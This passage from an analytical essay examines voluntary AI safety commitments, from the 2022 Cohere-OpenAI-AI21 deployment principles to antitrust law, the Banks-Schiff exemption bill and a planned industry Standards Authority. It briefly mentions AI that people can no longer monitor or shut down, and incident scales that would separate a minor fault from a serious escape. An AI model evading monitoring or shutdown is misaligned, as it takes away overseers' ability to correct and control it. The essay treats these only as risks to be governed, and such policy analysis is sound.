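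No evaluation catches everything, so providers should also document the weaknesses they know about. The recommendation gives insecure code as an example. A provider that knows its model sometimes writes such code should tell a customer who is building a programming assistant, and explain how to check the output before anyone runs it. Cohere's *Usage Guidelines* also ask customers to link to Cohere's description of the model so that their own users can read about its limits.

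### Working with other people

The last heading covers staff, outsiders and workers. Providers should build teams with diverse backgrounds and seek broad input, because a model may fail for groups its developers know little about. For instance, a content filter may treat harmless slang as abuse if nobody who speaks that way has tested it.

Providers should also publish what they learn about safety and misuse. A competitor that read OpenAI's account of its length limits, for example, could skip a measure that annoyed customers and stopped few misusers.

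Finally, providers should treat everyone in the supply chain with respect, including the people who label training data and review a model's output. To build a filter for violent text, for example, someone has to read examples of it. The recommendation says that these workers should be able to opt out of a given task and that providers should hold contractors to well-specified standards, though it doesn't say what those standards should be.

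TIME reported in January 2023 that the contractor Sama had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. The work took place before the June 2022 recommendation, so it did not break a promise OpenAI had already made. Even if it had happened afterwards, a reader could not have used the recommendation to decide whether the pay was acceptable.

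### The endorsements, and a different approach from Stanford

Five outside statements of support accompanied the text. Anthropic, which had no product on sale yet, wrote that language models have "significant inherent safety issues which need to be worked on" and called the practices an important step. Google said it was important to analyse models and training data to reduce harm and bias. Microsoft welcomed "this and other efforts" and wanted the industry to keep sharing its practices. John Bansemer, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), liked the idea of telling users where to take extra care.

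None of them promised to follow the practices. Several also had ties to the signatories: Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, Google supplied Cohere with computing power, and CSET's director of strategy, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. VentureBeat's *What development of LLM best practices from Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs* described the support as a possible sign of an emerging consensus. That seems right, but consensus is easy to reach when nobody has to commit to anything.

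Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, praised the three companies but also made the most substantial criticism. He said academics and civil society needed to help write more detailed norms because "the legitimacy of the process" matters along with the result.

Two weeks earlier, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, had argued that developers should not each decide alone how to release their models. One careless release could harm everyone, and developers that don't share what they know have to discover the same dangers separately. They cited Askell and colleagues on the collective action problem. They proposed a review board with members from universities, companies and civil society, which would work like this:

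1. A developer announces which models are available for study and which questions it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher sends in a short proposal that describes the project, the access it needs and how the researcher would manage the risks.
3. At least three reviewers assess it, one of them from the developer, and the board makes a recommendation.
4. The developer decides. It may reject the board's advice, but the wider community would see that it had.

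Norms would build up from these decisions, much as common law does from judges' rulings. Liang and colleagues expected disagreement about the right policy and cared more about how the community would settle that disagreement.

Their board would have handled only researchers' access, so it could not have replaced the companies' rules for paying customers. Reviewing proposals one at a time would have been impractical for the tens of thousands of developers already using OpenAI's API. Still, the point about process reveals a gap in the joint recommendation. Meta and the volunteer group EleutherAI were publishing models for download, and a developer cannot impose a rate limit on a model that runs on someone else's computer. The three signatories hoped their principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy", but they had based them on their experience with APIs, and no developer that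 favoured open release signed.

### Whether the text could change what a company did

The recommendation created some common knowledge, since each company had said in front of the others that misuse was worth preventing. It also gave outsiders a standard to judge companies by. VentureBeat applied it straight away, suggesting that the principle of thoughtful collaboration might be the hardest to follow and citing Google's dismissal of the former heads of its AI ethics team.

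But VentureBeat also called the principles rather abstract and saw no real way to enforce them, even against the companies that had signed. The text contains no thresholds, deadlines, monitoring or penalties. It mentions rate limits, for example, but sets no maximum, so a provider could allow a million requests a minute and still follow it.

Application approval shows what a firmer text might have achieved. Suppose two providers each win 1,000 new customers a month, and a provider that requires approval loses 100 of them to a rival that doesn't. Suppose also that going without approval leads to misuse that costs a provider the equivalent of 50 customers. The payoffs are then:

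| | Its rival requires approval | Its rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **It requires approval** | 1,000 | 900 |
| **It doesn't** | 1,050 | 950 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each provider gains 50 customers by dropping approval, whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with 950 instead of 1,000. A modest penalty would remove that incentive. If a company that broke a public promise to keep approval lost 60 customers through bad publicity, dropping approval would leave it with 990 customers instead of 1,000 if the other provider kept approval, and 890 instead of 900 if the other dropped it.

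The joint recommendation could not produce such a penalty, because it says that enforcement "may include" approval. A signatory could drop approval without breaking its word, so there was no breach for a journalist to report or a rival to punish. In the 2019 paper's terms, the companies never defined defection.

The recommendation could still have improved some of the five factors a little. Disclosed lessons make careful work easier for everyone, which increases the shared upside. If large customers had begun to demand the practices from every supplier, a careful provider would have lost less business to a careless one, which would have lowered its exposure. The recommendation was best placed to improve trust, since the companies had worked on it together and knew whom to call. It did little to reduce the advantage of cutting corners, and nothing in it affected how fast anyone trained or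 released a new model.

VentureBeat suggested that the companies may also have wanted to show "soft compliance" while the European Union was still drafting its AI Act. This is compatible with the other motive, but if so, the companies had more reason to sound responsible to regulators than to bind themselves.

### What the signatories kept

The companies wrote that they expected the recommendations "to change significantly over time" and promised to update them. They don't seem to have done so. In August 2026 OpenAI's page still had the June 2022 text, labeled preliminary. AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models* had the same wording in April 2025, below an advertisement for the company's system for planning and coordinating complex tasks. The text has no advice about AI agents that browse the web or send emails.

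OpenAI began to phase out application approval within five months. According to the list of changes in its *Usage policies* (2025), from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for approval, provided they followed the rules, and from 9 November they no longer had to register their applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public three weeks later.

OpenAI said it would monitor for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. In *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, a developer quotes its explanation that this would prevent misuse better "while reducing up-front friction for developers". The safety reason is plausible, because a form filters out people who describe a bad plan honestly, but a spammer can describe a tutoring app and build something else. OpenAI had also found that misuse came in forms it hadn't expected. The other reason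 is commercial, and outsiders can't tell how much each counted. The joint recommendation did not require OpenAI to show that the new system worked at least as well as the old one.

In late 2025 Cohere, another signatory, still required every developer to describe the intended use and get Cohere's approval. AI21 Labs, the third, reviewed custom models by hand in 2021 but now lets customers launch applications "without any additional approval" if they follow its rules. The three companies had endorsed the same recommendations but had different policies on one of the more demanding ones, and all of them could say they were following it.

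OpenAI has since brought back approval in a narrower form. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) introduces approval for intermediaries that provide access to its models, and adds the approval requirements for national security and law enforcement that OpenAI already had in a separate set of principles. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains, a company that lets other people use a model directly needs approval, but one that builds a model into its own app doesn't need it for that reason alone. Approval for intermediaries makes sense for safety because OpenAI can see less of what people do when they come through one. It may also protect OpenAI's business, because a rival could more easily hide that it was using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them if it went through an intermediary. The same update clarifies the ban on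 such training.

Disclosure has lasted better. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described banning a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel. The operators had filled the institute's website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, but other providers can now look for the same pattern. Publishing such reports also makes OpenAI look vigilant, which may be why the practice has lasted without enforcement.

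### The White House commitments and later guidance

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere and seven other companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024, but AI21 Labs never did.

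The eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) partly overlap with the joint recommendation. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, first released in 2023 and later expanded, resembles the recommendation more closely. Its guidance for models behind an API says providers should minimise "potential sources of bias in training corpora", the same phrase the three companies had used, so its drafters probably consulted the earlier text.

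| Joint recommendation, 2022 | White House, 2023 | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against harmful use | Only reports on appropriate and inappropriate uses | Terms of use that ban harmful applications |
| Rate limits, filters, application approval | Absent | All three |
| Evaluating models and correcting faults | Attacks on the model by staff and outside experts | Internal and external tests |
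| Documenting weaknesses | Public reports on limits and test results | Public reports, and advice for customers |
| Diverse teams and broad input | Mainly outside experts in testing | Mixed review teams and feedback from people affected |
| Disclosing lessons | Sharing among companies and governments | Incident reports and shared lessons |
| Respect for labellers | Absent | Pay above the local living wage, and a right to opt out of tasks |

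The White House added subjects that the three companies had left out, including protection of unreleased models against theft, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and marks that identify AI-generated images and sound. It also brought in most of the leading American developers, while the joint recommendation included only one company near the frontier of AI development.

Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company that was behind could therefore launch model after model without triggering those commitments, and in several theoretical models of AI races, the company that is behind has the most reason to take risks. When the second group signed in September, the administration changed those commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

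The larger weakness was the same as in 2022. The commitments didn't specify who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement.

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out what the companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. On protecting models against theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies, including Cohere, scored zero.

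These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its models well but doesn't say how gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep their security measures private. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI was testing its models and publishing reports before it signed. OpenAI (2025) listed its work with METR and Apollo Research and its rewards for reported flaws in an update on its commitments for the Paris AI summit, but companies choose what to include in such updates and will naturally choose their successes.

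Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, tailored to what each company does, with evidence that the public can check. This advice applies equally to the joint recommendation. Rishi Bommasani, one of Wang's coauthors, had helped write Stanford's proposal for a review board in 2022. The companies' commitments remained in place when the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

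### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI signed another joint statement, this time with Anthropic, its closest rival. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Investors had been nervous after a week of conflicting warnings, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

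Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same account, which said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, they would move their own systems to newer cryptography without the same weaknesses.

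Unlike the 2022 text, this one includes a deadline. Outsiders can check part of it, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which kinds of encryption its servers accept. They can't check the rest, including how many employees have read the findings, and the statement doesn't commit either company to inspecting the other's precautions. It also doesn't commit them to stop looking for such weaknesses. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

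In 2022 OpenAI recommended publishing lessons about misuse, and in 2026 it withheld its methods. Both choices can be right, because an account of how spammers behave helps other providers more than it helps spammers, while a method for breaking encryption is most useful to an attacker until everyone has replaced the vulnerable systems.

The cryptography case was also easier than most. Neither company could earn much by publishing an attack on encryption that it relies on itself, and both would have faced public anger and trouble with the government if they had. In the matrix, c was already low, so each had reason to be careful whatever the other did. Application approval was a more mundane matter, but companies that required it lost customers, and the 2022 signatories had not managed to bind themselves to it at all.

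## Industry standards bodies and competition law

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs could have signed a contract in 2022 to keep requiring approval of customers' applications, with a penalty for any company that stopped. The contract would have removed the incentive to drop the requirement, but it might have been illegal. Antitrust law rests on the assumption that customers do best when companies compete, so judges are suspicious when rivals agree not to compete.

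### Why an agreement on safety can break the law

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any harm. These include fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

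An agreement to delay a product can look like a limit on output, because customers have less to choose from in the meantime. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of several developers that want to let the US government examine their models for longer than the 30 days it has asked for. Each fears falling behind the others if it does so alone, but their lawyers would probably stop them from agreeing to do it together.

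Warning a rival about a security flaw is much safer, since each company remains free to decide what it sells and when. The risk grows if the companies also discuss prices or launch dates. Open technical standards are also usually lawful, because they are voluntary and open to everyone. OpenAI already takes part in the main international committee on AI standards and in a consortium led by the US standards institute, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

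| What the developers do | How an American court would probably see it |
|---|---|
| Agree on prices or on how much to sell | Illegal in itself |
| Agree to hold back models until they pass a test | Possibly illegal in itself, and hard to defend otherwise |
| Publish a common test that each may ignore | Usually lawful |
| Warn one another about a security flaw | Usually lawful |
| Jointly ask Congress to require the test | Lawful, even if the new law would hurt other companies |
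| Decide separately to wait | Lawful, because there is no agreement |

A good motive does little to justify an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court answered that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition is unsafe. The ruling is awkward for AI developers because OpenAI's policy team made a similar argument in 2019, that competition could make AI less safe.

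An offer to a rival can create legal risk even if the rival does not accept it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A developer that publicly offers to pause if its rivals do takes a similar risk, though a regulator would probably be less eager to punish a company for offering to be careful.

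For 24 years, companies could consult the government's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in April 2000. The guidelines set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups were able and willing to do similar work. Neither covered agreements that were illegal in themselves.

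The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They asked the public on 23 February 2026 what a replacement should cover, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The FTC's chairman complained that the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The comment period closed in April, and by August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security.

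The withdrawal did not change the law. The old guidelines would not have protected the agreements that matter most here, because the leading developers together have far more than 20% of their market and a joint delay might have been illegal in itself. The guidelines would have been more useful for joint research.

### Three developers agree to wait

Suppose three developers that together sell most of the leading models each plan to release a new model in March. All three new models can find and exploit flaws in software. The developers agree that none will release its model until outside testers have failed in at least 99 of 100 attempts to get a working attack out of it. All three models pass in June.

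A group of customers sues, arguing that competition among the new models would have lowered their bills by $50 million a month from March, so the agreement cost them $150 million. American courts triple antitrust damages, in this case to $450 million, and can order any one of the three companies to pay the whole sum.

If the judge decides that the agreement was a limit on output and illegal in itself, the developers' reasons don't count. If the judge applies the rule of reason, the developers can argue that the test made customers more willing to buy. Keeping hospitals safe from hackers would count for less, because it benefits the public and not competition. The customers can then reply that the developers could have achieved the same benefit less restrictively by publishing their test results in March and letting buyers decide.

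That version would be much easier to defend but would do much less. A buyer who wants a powerful hacking tool would welcome the news that a model had failed the test.

Hiring a shared auditor, as Alaga and Schuett proposed, would reduce the legal risk but not remove it. If each developer signs up because it knows the others are doing so, a judge may conclude that they made an agreement through the auditor.

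### Looking for room within the law

Cullen O'Keefe's *Antitrust-Compliant AI Industry Self-Regulation* suggests that a professional body for AI engineers, comparable to a medical or bar association, might forbid its members to build unsafe systems. Judges have sometimes been more lenient when a profession regulates itself. To have a chance of being assessed under the rule of reason, the ban should not directly affect prices or output, and it should correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge safety for themselves.

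He claimed only that this argument was plausible, not that it would win. The argument also has a practical weakness. AI engineers have no such body and need no licence, so even if they formed a body, a company could employ people who had not joined it.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield focused on European law in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They listed fourteen ways developers might cooperate, including the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist a rival, and looked for conflicts with competition law. They thought companies could reduce many of the conflicts by designing their cooperation carefully.

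European law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and enough competition remains. The three developers in the example might meet most of these conditions, but would struggle to meet the last if nobody else sold a comparable model.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The three carmakers had technology that could reduce pollution below the legal limit, but they agreed not to compete by using it to do so. An agreement about a safety technology can therefore leave the public worse off, and AI developers could similarly use a common standard as a reason to do no more than it requires.

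### A narrow exemption

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give AI companies more freedom to cooperate. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. One worry is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. But the bill also covers agreements to slow down AI development.

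The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance about a list of AI risks, and agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. The list includes help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer monitor or shut down. It also includes AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of the other dangers likely.

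The three developers could use it as follows:

1. They identify a listed risk, here an offensive cyber weapon.
2. Before the delay starts, they send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the risk and what they intend to hold back. They don't need the department's approval.
3. If customers sue, the developers must prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose". The bill allows only an insubstantial part of the action to have any other purpose.
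4. The attorney general can still ask a court to stop them if they can't prove this, or if the delay is likely to increase the listed risks overall. That might happen if hackers already had a similar Chinese model and the delay mostly kept better tools from the people defending against them.

An email in which a manager welcomed the extra three months of sales of the old model could therefore expose the company to costly legal liability. But the safeguards have gaps. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn that a delay resulted from an agreement. The bill's express statement that price-fixing and market-sharing remain illegal covers only exchanges of information, so the bill relies on the exclusive-purpose test to prevent them in agreed delays.

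The list of risks is also fairly short, so a contract to keep approving applications in order to stop spam and fake reviews would not qualify. And Congress can't exempt American companies from European law.

The bill could change the payoffs, though it would not make any developer cooperate. If an agreement to delay is lawful, the companies can add a financial penalty for breaking it, which lowers *c*, the payoff from cutting corners while a rival is careful.

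Congress has done something similar before. In April 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing information about cyberattacks was generally fine, but companies remained nervous because private plaintiffs could still sue. Twenty months later, Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. According to an analysis in Just Security, the law may have changed little about what was legal, but it made companies much surer of it. The analysis is not neutral, since it was written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors.

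The 2015 law that set this precedent could lapse, because it now depends on a stopgap that expires on 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the law to 2035.

The House version of the AI bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, according to FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Supporters also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Representative Bob Latta proposed adding a similar exemption to it, including protection for coordinated delays, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's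 *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), but by September the effort was described in the past tense. Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption by early December.

### Nuclear plants and chemical factories

Even if the law allowed developers to cooperate, they would still need a way to make one another keep their promises. Askell and colleagues compared two industries' attempts to do this, and preferred the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

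American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, inspect each plant and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO shares each plant's grade with the other utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting but doesn't publish it. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

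The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant could close down all the operators. Rees thought INPO had greatly improved safety, but only because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it.

His best example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where peer pressure failed until the government acted. INPO criticised the plant for years, and its managers did little. In March 1987 the commission shut it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's directors for changes in senior management, and the chief executive left the following year.

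Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO was not solely responsible for the decline, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

American chemical manufacturers adopted an industry program called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and openness, but faced no explicit penalties if they didn't.

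In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and may have done so more slowly. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join, perhaps because they needed to improve their reputations. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

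But the same two researchers found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Advice from other companies is useful to a manager who already wants to prevent something, but it does little to reduce harms that fall on other people.

By analogy, a voluntary AI body might do well at preventing model theft, which hurts the developer, and poorly at reducing harms to other people. The analogy with INPO is weaker because nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in their own regions and had little to lose by helping each other, while AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide. It is also easier to inspect a reactor for known faults than a new model for unknown ones.

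### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and helped set up a fund for safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities.

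Members take part voluntarily. The Forum can't inspect a company, make it run a test or stop a release, so in these respects it resembles Responsible Care more than INPO. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any startup.

Competition law limits even what the Forum's members can share with each other. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in testimony quoted by Just Security that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" when discussing how to spot distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. All the members want to stop distillation, so if they can't talk freely about that, they will find it harder still to discuss slowing down.

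Antitrust law is also a convenient excuse for not cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and issued a joint statement on cryptography in December 2026, both without an antitrust exemption. Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The law can explain why developers have not agreed to delay a model together, but not why they publish so little about their own safety spending, which each could disclose on its own.

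### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected the industry to pay for most of it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on this idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* that the three had discussed such a body before Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September.

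*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports about the planned body, whose name is tentative. According to those reports, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Nobody had yet explained how it would enforce any of this.

The companies take as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and punishes misconduct. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so one that FINRA expels is more or less out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

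The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight as well. According to Stan, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They decided to go ahead alone and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They do not appear to have launched it by 5 December.

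Without government backing, the Authority would be structured like FINRA but lack its power. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave, losing only the value that customers, insurers and investors placed on membership. That value could become considerable. For example, if insurers refused to cover models without a certificate, they would put some of the pressure on developers that a regulator applies elsewhere.

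Government oversight would also help with antitrust law, since judges are more tolerant of private rules when a public agency supervises them. A private body that only publishes tests and certifies auditors should be fairly safe from antitrust challenges. The Authority would be most useful in a race if it could order its members to hold back a model, but that power would also carry the most antitrust risk. It would raise the same difficulty that the three developers face in the example, and the Authority would probably need the Banks-Schiff exemption or something like it.

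OpenAI has not offered the Authority as a substitute for law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the company wants mandatory national safety rules and will work on industry standards in the meantime, "with or without government support". Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it.

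### OpenAI's proposal for global standards

On 21 September OpenAI asked the US government to lead an international effort as well. The proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, concerns the most capable models, especially AI that helps build its successors. Existing AI safety institutes in about ten countries would contribute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would coordinate the work.

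*OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes standards that might cover how to measure the amount of research AI does by itself inside a company, which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and common severity levels for safety incidents.

Such definitions would fill a gap in the 2022 recommendation, which did not make clear what would count as a breach. If two companies use the same scale, a rival can tell whether one of them had a minor fault or a serious escape. The definitions would also be timely. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. They would need to agree on which incidents those are.

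Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law, so they would bind nobody until a legislature acted. Leaving that decision to governments avoids most of the antitrust problem, because companies may jointly ask a government for rules and must then obey whatever it enacts. The standards would not be licences, and they would not require anyone to approve a model before its release.

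### Whether the leaders would write rules for themselves

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wrote that the dispute was "over who writes" the guardrails, who takes part and whose interests they protect. He did not object to guardrails themselves. Cohere had written principles with OpenAI four years earlier, but this time it was not included.

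An analyst quoted by the Associated Press similarly accused the top companies of using safety to build "a wall or a moat within this sector". Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that some critics fear the new body could shut out smaller companies and developers of open models. Meta, which belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, is also not among the three companies planning the Authority.

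Part of the objection is that a fixed cost is a heavier burden on smaller companies. If testing and certifying a model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 10% for one that brings in $200 million. Large companies may welcome a rule that costs them money if it costs their challengers a larger share of their revenue.

A standard can also exclude a better product. Around 1980, a manufacturer of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted the main American electrical code to permit it. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had argued that plastic was a fire risk, and may have believed it. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the verdict against one of them stand, even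 though many local governments routinely adopted the code as law.

AI standards could exclude open models the way the electrical code excluded plastic conduit. A standard that requires developers to monitor every user and cut off those who misuse the model would rule out any model that people can download. There are genuine safety reasons for such a rule, but it would also remove the cheapest competitors of the three companies that wrote it.

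OpenAI argues that safety requirements should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. Lehane writes that startups and small developers should be exempt, and that safety rules should not become a hidden policy against open models. He also argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the leading companies now largely set their own rules. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman has also warned against concentrating AI power among a few organisations, while supporting shared standards and independent auditors.

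The objection is much weaker if the rules bind only the leaders, who would pay for the tests and accept the delays while everyone else caught up. But a voluntary certificate can spread beyond the companies it was meant for. Once hospitals and banks require it, a small developer has to get one too, even if the Authority's rules exempt small developers. A successful challenger would also eventually reach the frontier and become subject to rules that its competitors had written.

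Gomez also has an interest, since Cohere sells to businesses and would gain if its larger rivals had to slow down and it did not. His argument is a good reason to let outsiders help write the proposed tests, much as Percy Liang had argued in 2022, but it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

American law gives standards organisations limited protection in antitrust cases. Since 2004, an organisation that registers with the government has been judged under the rule of reason and has faced single rather than triple damages. To qualify, it must be open to those affected, balance their interests, seek consensus and allow appeals, so a body controlled only by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not qualify. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part, so all three would still have reason to be careful about what they agreed in a qualifying body.
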